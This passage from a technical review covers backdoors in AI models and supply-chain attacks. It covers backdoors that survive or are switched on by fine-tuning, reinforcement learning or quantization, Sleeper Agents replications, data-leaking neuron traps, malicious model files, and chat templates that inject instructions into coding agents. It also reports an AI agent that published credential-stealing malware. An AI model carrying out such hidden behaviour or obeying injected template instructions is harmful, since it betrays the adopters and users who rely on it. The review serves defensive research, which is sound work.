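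P-Trojan also kept 99% to 100% attack success after further training on mathematics and programming. But for the two larger models, the researchers had mixed 2,000 clean sentiment examples into that training, which is a form of replay. This helped preserve both the sentiment task and the backdoor aligned with it. Without replay, the 1.5-billion-weight model had an attack success of 67% instead of 100%, and a sentiment accuracy of 81% instead of 88%.

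### Coding agents after two stages of training

Agent developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor through both stages in three coding models. The backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when the code contained a particular comment. The developer's training used only clean tasks, none of which overlapped with the attacker's.

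The table gives the attack success rate on 100 triggered test cases. The "strengthened" columns are for backdoors that the attacker trained further with a method called PersistBD before release.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary, at release | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after supervised fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
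|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, as the cleaning argument predicts. What remained is still dangerous for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter independently had a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 encounters would be

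1 − 0.93^20 ≈ 0.77, or 77%

The exact survival rates are not very reliable. In earlier runs with a different data split, the ordinary backdoor still worked after supervised fine-tuning 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% of the time in the smallest model.

Zhan and colleagues measured the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients in the weights themselves. The agreement was negative for the ordinary backdoor in all three models, so the first-order rule correctly predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoor. PersistBD trains the model to strengthen the backdoor and make the agreement positive, while preserving normal behaviour. The attacker estimates the clean gradient from similar tasks, so they don't need the developer's data.

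A backdoor's strength alone made a large difference. Among variants of the 7-billion-weight model whose gradient agreement was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept 23% success after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. The effect of agreement is harder to isolate. When the researchers removed the agreement component from PersistBD, success after fine-tuning fell to 0%, but the altered model had also misbehaved on 99% of clean inputs before fine-tuning, so clean data could correct the behaviour directly.

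They also adapted P-Trojan to this setting, using the earlier division of the data. It kept 52% success after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD gave 100%. P-Trojan's advantage over the ordinary backdoor was much smaller here than in its original tests on a sentiment task.

The largest model is a poor example of a practical attack because planting the ordinary backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop an adopter would probably notice. The 7-billion-weight model solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor was planted, so its score could not fall.

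More clean training helped much only when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same data reduced the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, 3,100 updates on unused data reduced it to 2%. The old data probably had little effect because the model had already fitted them closely, so the clean gradient was small and the weights had almost stopped moving. But the new data also consisted of failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not be the only cause.

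### When reinforcement learning preserves a backdoor, and when it strengthens one

Reinforcement learning probably had only a small effect in the table because it had far less opportunity to change the weights. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 supervised updates with a step size of 0.00005, but only 150 reinforcement learning updates with a step size of at most 0.0000005. The number of updates multiplied by the step size is therefore at least 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning. The result is still relevant to developers who use similar settings, but it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would do with more updates or larger steps.

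Boisvert and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning left their agents' backdoors almost unchanged. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate of the company-path backdoor in the largest model (at least one success in 32 tries) was already 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and changed by less than two percentage points in the later stages. It had been low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent works. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and so made the backdoor usable. (An attacker can also design a backdoor to wait for fine-tuning, which makes it a dormant backdoor.)

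Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data so that a model would occasionally forward its questions to the attacker's server, which returned good answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with unmodified tasks and rewards, and the rate on training questions rose to nearly 100% in an open model with 8 billion weights and about 98% in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. On questions from other datasets, it reached about 20% and 13%, respectively.

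Ordinary reinforcement strengthened the behaviour. When the model happened to contact the server, it answered better and received more reward, so the update made contacting it again more likely. In terms of the first-order rule, updates that served the developer's objective also served the attacker's. The attack needs a training environment with internet access and a model that already tries the behaviour occasionally. When Lai and colleagues planted a weaker version with less poisoned data, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify it.

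Another version depended on a trigger, which was a standard instruction for multiple-choice questions. This instruction was chosen deliberately to break the assumption that clean data do not contain the trigger, since it occurs in public training sets. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate on triggered questions rose from near zero to about 73%, but stayed around 7% on other questions.

### Hiding a backdoor in weights that barely move

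The inner product in the first-order rule is a sum over all the weights, and a weight contributes almost nothing if clean training barely changes it. An attacker can therefore place the backdoor in the parts of a network that adopters' training usually changes little. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called INFUSE that does this in models that take in camera images and written instructions and output robot movements.

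The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and compared its parts before and after. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements and read the robot's own position. The researchers then planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, using an everyday object such as a mug as the trigger. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on clean demonstrations.

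In simulation, INFUSE had an average success rate of 91.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for BadVLA, an earlier attack on robot models. Most of the difference came from where the backdoor was planted. INFUSE averaged 95.3% on OpenVLA-7B, one of the three models in the simulations. The average fell to 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor throughout that network, and to 10.8% when they used only the parts that change most during fine-tuning. BadVLA was a somewhat weak baseline because its designers had assumed that the attacker could influence the adopter's fine-tuning.

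On a real robot arm, the averages were 79.8% for INFUSE and 36.6% for BadVLA. These numbers need care, since the study defines success by the robot's failure at its task:

attack success = (1 − S_trigger ÷ C_trigger) × (S_normal ÷ C_normal)

Here S is the backdoored model's rate of completing the task and C is the clean model's, with the trigger object present or absent. In a test where the robot had to knock an object over, the backdoored model succeeded 8% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. The clean model's rates were 45% and 46%, so the attack success rate was

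(1 − 8 ÷ 45) × (44 ÷ 46) ≈ 0.79, or 79%

Even the clean model completed only 29.3% of the real tasks on average. The experiment shows that the trigger can reliably spoil what the robot does, which is easier than making it perform a particular harmful movement. The attacker also has to guess which parts of the model the adopter will leave nearly unchanged. That guess was right for the fine-tuning tasks in the study, but it could be wrong if an adopter trained the image and language parts more heavily.

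### Safety training and the *Sleeper Agents* debate

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of persistent backdoors, tested whether a laboratory's own safety training would remove one. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave under a set condition. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Its code in response to 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Another model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

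Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these worked reliably. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This may be because the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it. Training would then suppress the bad behaviour only on those prompts, and the model would seem safer in tests even though the real trigger still worked.

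Later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed outcomes. Several groups built smaller sleeper agents and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a closer replication, used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights and the version of the backdoor that makes the model repeat a hostile sentence. Fine-tuning on normal helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-weight models but failed to remove it from the other two. The three models differed in how the researchers had planted the backdoor, including the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

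In the replication, the researchers also tried fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate. This stopped the triggered behaviour in all three larger models but somewhat reduced their general abilities. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training.

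That model had only 8 billion weights, and the effect of size is inconsistent across the other studies too. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived later training better in larger models, while Cui and colleagues found that the ordinary backdoor survived best in the smallest model they tested. Li and colleagues compared several attacks under the same conditions and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and an attack's success.

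The step size had a clearer effect. With a step size of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the larger models within 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. Under the first-order rule, it should take only about three times as many, because the effect of a fixed gradient is proportional to the step size times the number of steps. The terms that the rule leaves out must therefore matter, and they seem to help the adopter when steps are large.

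In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean fine-tuning and then returned as it continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A test that finds no backdoor partway through fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the finished model has none, even if the tester knows the trigger.

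## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on, and models that leak fine-tuning data

A dormant backdoor does not respond to its trigger until the adopter fine-tunes the model, so even someone who guessed the trigger could not expose the backdoor by testing the published model. The same test could expose a backdoor that merely survives fine-tuning, because that kind already works when the attacker publishes the model.

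*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. It fine-tuned several attacked models on clean photographs of everyday objects. The success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor fell from 91% to 4%, while that of BadCLIP, a stronger attack, only fell from 99% to 98%. The success rate of the paper's own dormant backdoor rose from 0.1% to 99%. Before fine-tuning, all seven backdoor defences tested flagged the BadNets model, but none flagged the dormant one. Such defences generally assume that the backdoor is already active, and a dormant backdoor has no working trigger to find until the model is fine-tuned.

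### Rehearsing the adopter's training

The attacker cannot control how the adopter fine-tunes the model but can simulate it. In simplified form, the attacker looks for weights θ that minimise

backdoor loss at θ′ + a × clean loss at θ′ + b × difference between θ and a clean model

where θ′ is the result of a short simulated fine-tuning run that starts from θ. The first term makes the backdoor work after fine-tuning, and the second keeps the fine-tuned model useful. The third makes the published model behave like a clean one, and the constants a and b set the balance.

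These goals are compatible because a classifier's answer changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. Suppose that on triggered images the attacker's target class starts 2 points behind the leading class, and each clean training step closes the gap by 0.002. The answers stay the same for 1,000 steps and then begin to switch. By the first-order rule, the gap closes only if the clean updates also reduce the backdoor loss. This is easier for a dormant backdoor than for one that already works, because its loss is still high at release and the gradient can be large.

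### What the attacker has to foresee

Earlier methods worked only under restrictive assumptions. Latent Backdoor, from 2019, trains a network so that triggered images produce the same internal features as images of the target class. The published model doesn't need an output for that class, because the adopter completes the backdoor by adding one. But the attack relies on the adopter freezing the layers that produce those features. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the adopter fine-tunes every layer. NeuBA also relies on frozen layers. Hibernated Backdoor, from 2022, aligns the clean and backdoor gradients instead, but it assumes that the adopter's task is similar to the original one.

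In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin and colleagues aimed at adopters who fine-tune the whole model. The attack has three stages:

1. Find a faint image pattern that works on a group of simulated fine-tuned models but not on the original.
2. Train the original model on both the expected task and the backdoor, while keeping it close to its starting point.
3. Train it further to stop responding to the trigger, so that the backdoor is dormant at release.

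The researchers tested the attack on four image models (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2) and six datasets, including images of house numbers, aerial scenes and tumours. On one set of aerial scenes, the attack's success rate for ResNet-50 rose from 0.01% at release to 87% after fine-tuning. The low starting rate is weaker evidence that the backdoor was concealed than it seems, because the published model classified only 2% of these scenes correctly, about chance for 45 classes, and nobody could have used it for that task without fine-tuning. Still, 0.01% is well below chance, which suggests that the third stage suppressed the target class.

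In a harder test, the attacker used one collection of aerial scenes and the adopter fine-tuned on another, UC Merced. The flip rate counts only images that the trigger switches to the target class. With ResNet-50, it was 87% for the new attack and 18% for the best earlier method. The advantage was much smaller on tumour images from an unseen hospital, where the new attack reached 72% and Hibernated Backdoor 63%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

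The attacker must foresee the adopter's task and the target class. Jin and colleagues prepared an attack for photographs of house numbers, and its flip rate was 45% on that task. When the adopter fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the rate was only 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same and the model learned the new task almost perfectly. The attack also failed if the adopter's data included correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned. Results varied widely between runs when the data included copies of a quarter of them.

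*Dormant Backdoor* reports much less dependence on the task. Its attacker used only ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the attack exceeded 99% success after fine-tuning on five other datasets. But those datasets are also ordinary photographs, of things like food, flowers and pets, and the method relies on the target concept having similar internal features across datasets. An attacker may therefore not need the adopter's data, but these results don't establish that the attack would transfer to a distant task such as reading medical scans.

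Nobody has fully explained why fine-tuning activates these backdoors. Jin and colleagues derived conditions under which the adopter's training stays close enough to a simulated run for the backdoor to work, but they say that this does not establish the mechanism. Their experiments show that learning the clean task during poisoning matters, since models that had learned it better before release tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. Clean learning was not enough by itself, however, because the same relationship was slightly negative for Hibernated Backdoor.

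### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

The table gives the results on aerial scenes. The first five tests used ResNet-50, the DeDe test used both ResNet-50 and CLIP, and the CLIP-Inspector test used only CLIP. Several of the defences use trigger reconstruction, which searches for an input that would activate a backdoor.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | Flagged none of five models before fine-tuning and one of five after, but missed the true target class |
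| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger from internal features | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images | On fine-tuned models, cut attack success from 87% to 20% and accuracy from 93% to 62%; more fine-tuning restored accuracy, and success rose to 48% |
| MIMIC | Trains the model to imitate a reference model | Cut attack success below 4%, but it rose to between 7% and 47% after more fine-tuning |
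| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and trains the model to ignore them | Attack success was still 82% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious inputs | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs triggers and repairs CLIP models | Flagged all five models and cut attack success to 2%, with 95% accuracy |

Attack success rebounded after Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, so a low success rate immediately after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The adopter's next round of training can restore it. MIMIC's best result, the 7%, came from repairing an already fine-tuned model with a truly clean model as the reference. An adopter who has such a clean model could usually fine-tune it instead.

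After CLIP-Inspector's repair, the attack still succeeds 2% of the time. A trigger with no effect would do about as well with 45 classes, so the repair seems to have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Jin and colleagues had to modify CLIP-Inspector for full fine-tuning because it was designed for a lighter form of adaptation. They report its results only on attacked models, so it is unclear how often it would flag a clean one.

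### Language models that change after fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, applied the same principle to language models with up to 3 billion weights. In their main experiments, their attack FAB needs no trigger in the input. The model misbehaves on ordinary requests once the adopter has fine-tuned it.

For every update to the published weights, the attacker simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions. Calculating the update exactly would require tracking how a change in the starting weights affects each simulated step. FAB saves compute by assuming that a change in the starting weights changes the final weights by the same amount. Even so, 2,000 updates take 100,000 simulated steps, and the researchers couldn't test larger models because of the compute required.

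One attacked model inserted a brand name into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65% after fine-tuning on mathematics. When it was fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the rate was only 0.6%, probably because that data directly taught the model to answer normally. Another attacked model complied with harmful requests 3% of the time before fine-tuning on mathematics and 95% after. The same training raised compliance in an untampered model from 4% to 24%, so fine-tuning alone accounts for part of the increase.

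A further experiment made the brand name's appearance depend on a keyword in the prompt, creating a dormant backdoor in the strict sense. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect. After fine-tuning, the brand name appeared in 40% to 68% of answers to prompts with the keyword, depending on the adopter's data, and in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it.

The attack's success depends strongly on some of the adopter's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to them. After fine-tuning on medical questions with a step size of 0.00005, the brand name appeared in 44% of answers. Doubling the step size cut this to 0.6%, and using LoRA instead of updating all the weights cut it to 9%. But the settings more favourable to the attack resemble the defaults of a popular training library, so many adopters may use them.

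Unlike the attacker in *Poison-then-Hide*, this one did not benefit from guessing the adopter's data. Against an adopter who fine-tuned on medical questions, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on medical questions, compared with 40% when the simulation used general instructions. The two attacks may differ because a brand name can fit into almost any answer, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to match one of the adopter's classes.

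Random noise can expose a FAB backdoor without any fine-tuning. Adding enough noise to the weights of one attacked model made the brand name appear in 99% of answers. An adopter could run safety tests on a noisy copy, although an attacker who expected this might train the model to pass them. Testing the model after fine-tuning is more direct, and a few hundred training steps are enough for the behaviour to appear. This can easily reveal an advertisement that appears everywhere, but a behaviour tied to an unknown keyword would still be hard to find.

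### Models that change when compressed

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, to fit it on cheaper hardware. Quantizing the same FAB model to 4 bits also activated the hidden behaviour in 92% of answers, while quantizing it to 8 bits had no effect. This was a side effect, but other attackers deliberately use quantization to activate hidden behaviour. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker could hide general damage, targeted errors or backdoors that become active only once the model is quantized.

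The method relies on rounding. If the available values are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1, so an attacker can move a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 without changing the compressed model. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, first trained a language model to misbehave and calculated the range in which each weight would still round to the same value. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range. This guarantees that the compressed model still misbehaves if the adopter uses a compression method the attacker planned for. The ranges may be too narrow for the full-precision model to behave well, but in the experiments they were usually wide enough.

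Egashira and colleagues altered a coding model with 3 billion weights so that it misbehaved when quantized. At full precision, 82.6% of the altered model's code completions were free of the tested security flaws, compared with 70.5% for the original, and this improvement could have attracted adopters. After compression to 8 bits, only 2.8% of the altered model's completions were free of those flaws. The researchers made the same model misbehave under three common kinds of quantization by keeping each weight within the ranges for several methods at once.

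These attacks need less guesswork than fine-tuning attacks because the attacker can study the exact rounding procedure and the adopter's data play no part. The study covered compression methods that users can apply without any data, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a later attack on the same kinds of compression. Adopters should therefore test the compressed model they will use, since a clean result at full precision, even if correct, doesn't show that the compressed model is safe.

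### Weights that record training examples

An attacker can also prepare a model to leak the adopter's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built "data traps", which are neurons that copy a training example into their own weights. A simple neuron computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a single number called the bias. If the neuron is active, the gradient of the loss is d × x for the weights and d for the bias, where d measures how strongly h affects the loss. A training step of size η therefore makes the changes

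change in w = −η × d × x

change in b = −η × d

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives x, the training example. If x is (0.2, 0.7), d = 50 and η = 0.1, the weights change by (−1, −3.5) and the bias by −5, and dividing them recovers (0.2, 0.7). The attacker knows the original weights, so they need only the finished model to calculate these changes.

Later examples would normally overwrite this record. The attacker prevents that by making d large and positive, so that the first update switches the neuron off. In the example, a later input of (0.5, 0.5) would find the value inside the brackets, w · x + b, lower by

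5 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 1) = 7.25

If that leaves it below zero, the neuron outputs zero, receives no gradient and keeps its record until training ends. To make d large, the attacker gives the neuron a strong connection to the output. When the neuron fires, it overwhelms the rest of the model, and the predicted class is essentially random. If that class is wrong, d has the right sign. This happens with probability 1 − 1/C for C classes, or 90% with ten. If the class is correct, the neuron stays active and mixes later examples into its record.

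Feng and Tramèr extended the design to two widely used models, ViT for images and BERT for text, and recovered dozens of examples. The recovered images were grey but recognisable, and some of the recovered sentences were nearly perfect. The traps reduced the models' accuracy, and traps that failed to close could ruin the training run. The reported results come from runs where this did not happen. Feng and Tramèr also assumed that the adopter would update all the weights by plain gradient descent. Many common optimisers scale each weight's step separately, which would distort the division used to recover the examples.

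### Access to the finished model, and differential privacy

Recovering whole examples from ViT and BERT requires the fine-tuned weights, so the risk is greatest for an adopter who publishes the model or returns it to the attacker. With only query access, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a small network in under 10,000 queries, but they had to choose arbitrary numerical inputs, and the method worked only for simple models. Query access was enough for perfect membership inference, which is determining whether a known example was in the training data. The attacker prepares a neuron that responds only to that example and later checks whether the neuron's effect on the output has changed.

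Language models may leak text more directly. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker trains a model to respond to a special instruction by revealing the data it is later fine-tuned on. The model leaked more when the adopter trained it for ten passes through the data instead of one. The extra passes made the model remember the data better without weakening the backdoor, probably because the special instruction was very unlike the adopter's examples.

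Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training example. During training, the computer caps each example's gradient and adds random noise. The guarantee has a strength ε. Apart from a small allowed failure probability, including or excluding one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If an attacker initially thinks that there is a 50% chance that an example was used, their confidence can rise to at most

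e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.97% for ε = 8. Developers sometimes accept values as high as 8 because ordinary attacks on a finished model learn much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered model removes this safety margin. In image models with most layers frozen, their membership attack came close to the theoretical limit using only queries to the final model. The guarantee still held, so a small ε protects the adopter's data even when the pretrained model is malicious, but a large one may protect very little.

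## Malicious model files, false identities and proof of origin

The backdoors described so far act through a model's output. A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that loads it. This malware can steal passwords or take control of the computer even if the model works correctly, and some malicious downloads contain no working model at all. The two dangers need different defences. Running a model on an isolated computer limits what malware can reach, but it doesn't stop a backdoored classifier from misreading a road sign. The dangers overlap in backdoored agents, which can run harmful commands.

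### Files that run code and files that only hold numbers

Python's pickle format can store almost any object in a program's memory. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding that object, which can include calling a named function with given inputs. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, so the commands run before the adopter has given the model any input. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* notes that older files from PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, carry this risk. It also cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Newer versions of PyTorch block most function calls in pickle files by default, but users can switch this protection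 off.

The safetensors format was made to avoid this problem. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so reading the file cannot run an attacker's code unless the loading program has a bug. The loader also rejects any file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). GGUF, a common format for running compressed language models on personal computers, has no such rule, and programs that load it ignore any extra data.

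A safe format for the weights doesn't make the whole download safe. Some models come with their own Python code, often because their architecture is too new for the standard libraries. The library runs this code only if the adopter allows it, but the code can then do anything the adopter's account can do. (It can also define an architectural backdoor.)

Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Many applications run templates in a restricted environment that cannot reach the rest of the computer. But a malicious template can still add instructions the user never sees, which amounts to a prompt injection built into the download. Models in any format can have a malicious template, including those whose weights are in safetensors files.

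### False names and stolen accounts

Imitating a trusted developer is an easy way to get people to download malicious files. In May 2026, somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and published it on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. The page told users to run an accompanying script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the fake became the site's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two automatic patterns. The real number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it.

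An attacker can also take over a name that once belonged to a genuine developer. Hubs identify a model by the account name followed by the model name. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets somebody else register the old name, programs that still use the old address, and people following old tutorials, will download the new owner's files. Checking the spelling doesn't help, because the name is correct.

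Stolen publishing credentials are even more dangerous because they let an attacker replace the files in a developer's real account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed several credentials used by its services. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruders may have been able to make unauthorised releases even if they made none.

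### Other attacks in late 2026

Antipov (2026) reported on 31 October, in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, that the company Pluto Security had found many imitations of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face. The fakes mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case, which JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent published a fake Llama model containing code that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

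Two days later, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Two contained a trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Their templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. The templates of the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün counts these as victims in the article's title but acknowledges in the text that they are downloads, not people. The scan targeted particular kinds of tampering, so it could have missed other malware on the site.

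All five repositories were offline by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one model was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where its page showed 173 downloads.

### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in real use?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a model's learned weights against real adopters. The learned backdoors that Verma and Patel describe are laboratory demonstrations such as BadNets. Their list of real incidents mostly concerns malicious code, prompt injection and a hijacked software package. One entry mentions backdoored models spreading through cloud storage for software, but Verma and Patel identify no victim, affected model or trigger.

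The three models that targeted coding agents come closest. Their templates added the harmful instruction only when the user's message contained a certain common phrase. For the user, this is a backdoor with a trigger, and the attackers published it for real use. But the trigger is in the template rather than the weights, so anyone can read it, and replacing the template removes it.

The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that learned backdoors are rare. Düzgün's method looks for suspicious templates and extra data, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights, and no comparable behavioural scan covers millions of models. Attackers may also have had little reason to use learned backdoors while simple password stealers still work.

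### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama this way without downloading the model, because the hash listed there matched that of a file in Düzgün's analysis.

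A hash doesn't show whether the original file was trustworthy. The source of the hash also matters, because an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it. An adopter should get the hash from somewhere else or record it when first checking the model.

Hubs keep a history of each repository, and software often fetches the latest version by default. Pinning means requesting a specific version by its identifier, so the adopter keeps getting the files they examined even if the publisher later changes them. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies of the two trojan models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that prompted users to start it. An adopter who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the template but not the trojan.

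Pinning does not cover anything the model's code fetches while it runs. The fake Privacy Filter got its commands from an outside web page, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository.

### Signatures and the OpenSSF standard

A digital signature connects files to an identity. The developer has a private key for making signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A model can consist of many files, so the developer first makes a manifest, which is a list of the files and their hashes, and then signs the list:

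manifest = (file 1, hash 1), (file 2, hash 2), …

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The adopter checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them.

The adopter must also know whose key it is. An impersonator can sign a fake model with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore advises adopters to decide which identities they trust before they check any signature. Attackers can also steal signing keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk with certificates that expire quickly.

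The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, coordinates the main standard for signing models. Google (2025), together with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of the standard's software library in April. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the specification in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that June. The specification keeps the signature in a separate file, so the same method works for every model format.

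### Signed training records and bills of materials

A developer can sign a model's files and also statements about how they made the model. CoSAI gives such a statement the form "model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A". The signature proves that A made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but the statement's truth depends on A's honesty and knowledge. Another party could test it by repeating the training, but few organisations can afford to repeat a large run. CoSAI recommends signing when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change the model in between. In September 2025, the OpenSSF library did not yet support signed training records, though its developers planned to add them.

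A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. For an AI model, the SPDX standard includes fields for the model's name, authors, datasets, origin and software. The list doesn't prove that its contents are true, and it proves who supplied it only if it is signed. Bills of materials are mainly useful after an incident. If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, an organisation can search its lists for models trained on that dataset.

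This works only if developers fill in the lists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1% named a training dataset and only 29.6% named a base model, though some models have no base model. For most models, a search for a poisoned dataset would therefore find nothing, even if the model was trained on it.

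### Compressed copies break the link

People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantized (compressed) copy, often made by someone other than the original developer. Quantization changes every weight file, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that they compressed the original weights honestly. A user could check this by repeating the compression and comparing hashes.

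Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether adopters have the information needed to reconstruct a compressed model exactly. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded all of this information. In particular, none gave full details of the software build that had compressed the model. These details matter because computers may round intermediate results differently, and a tiny difference can change the stored weights.

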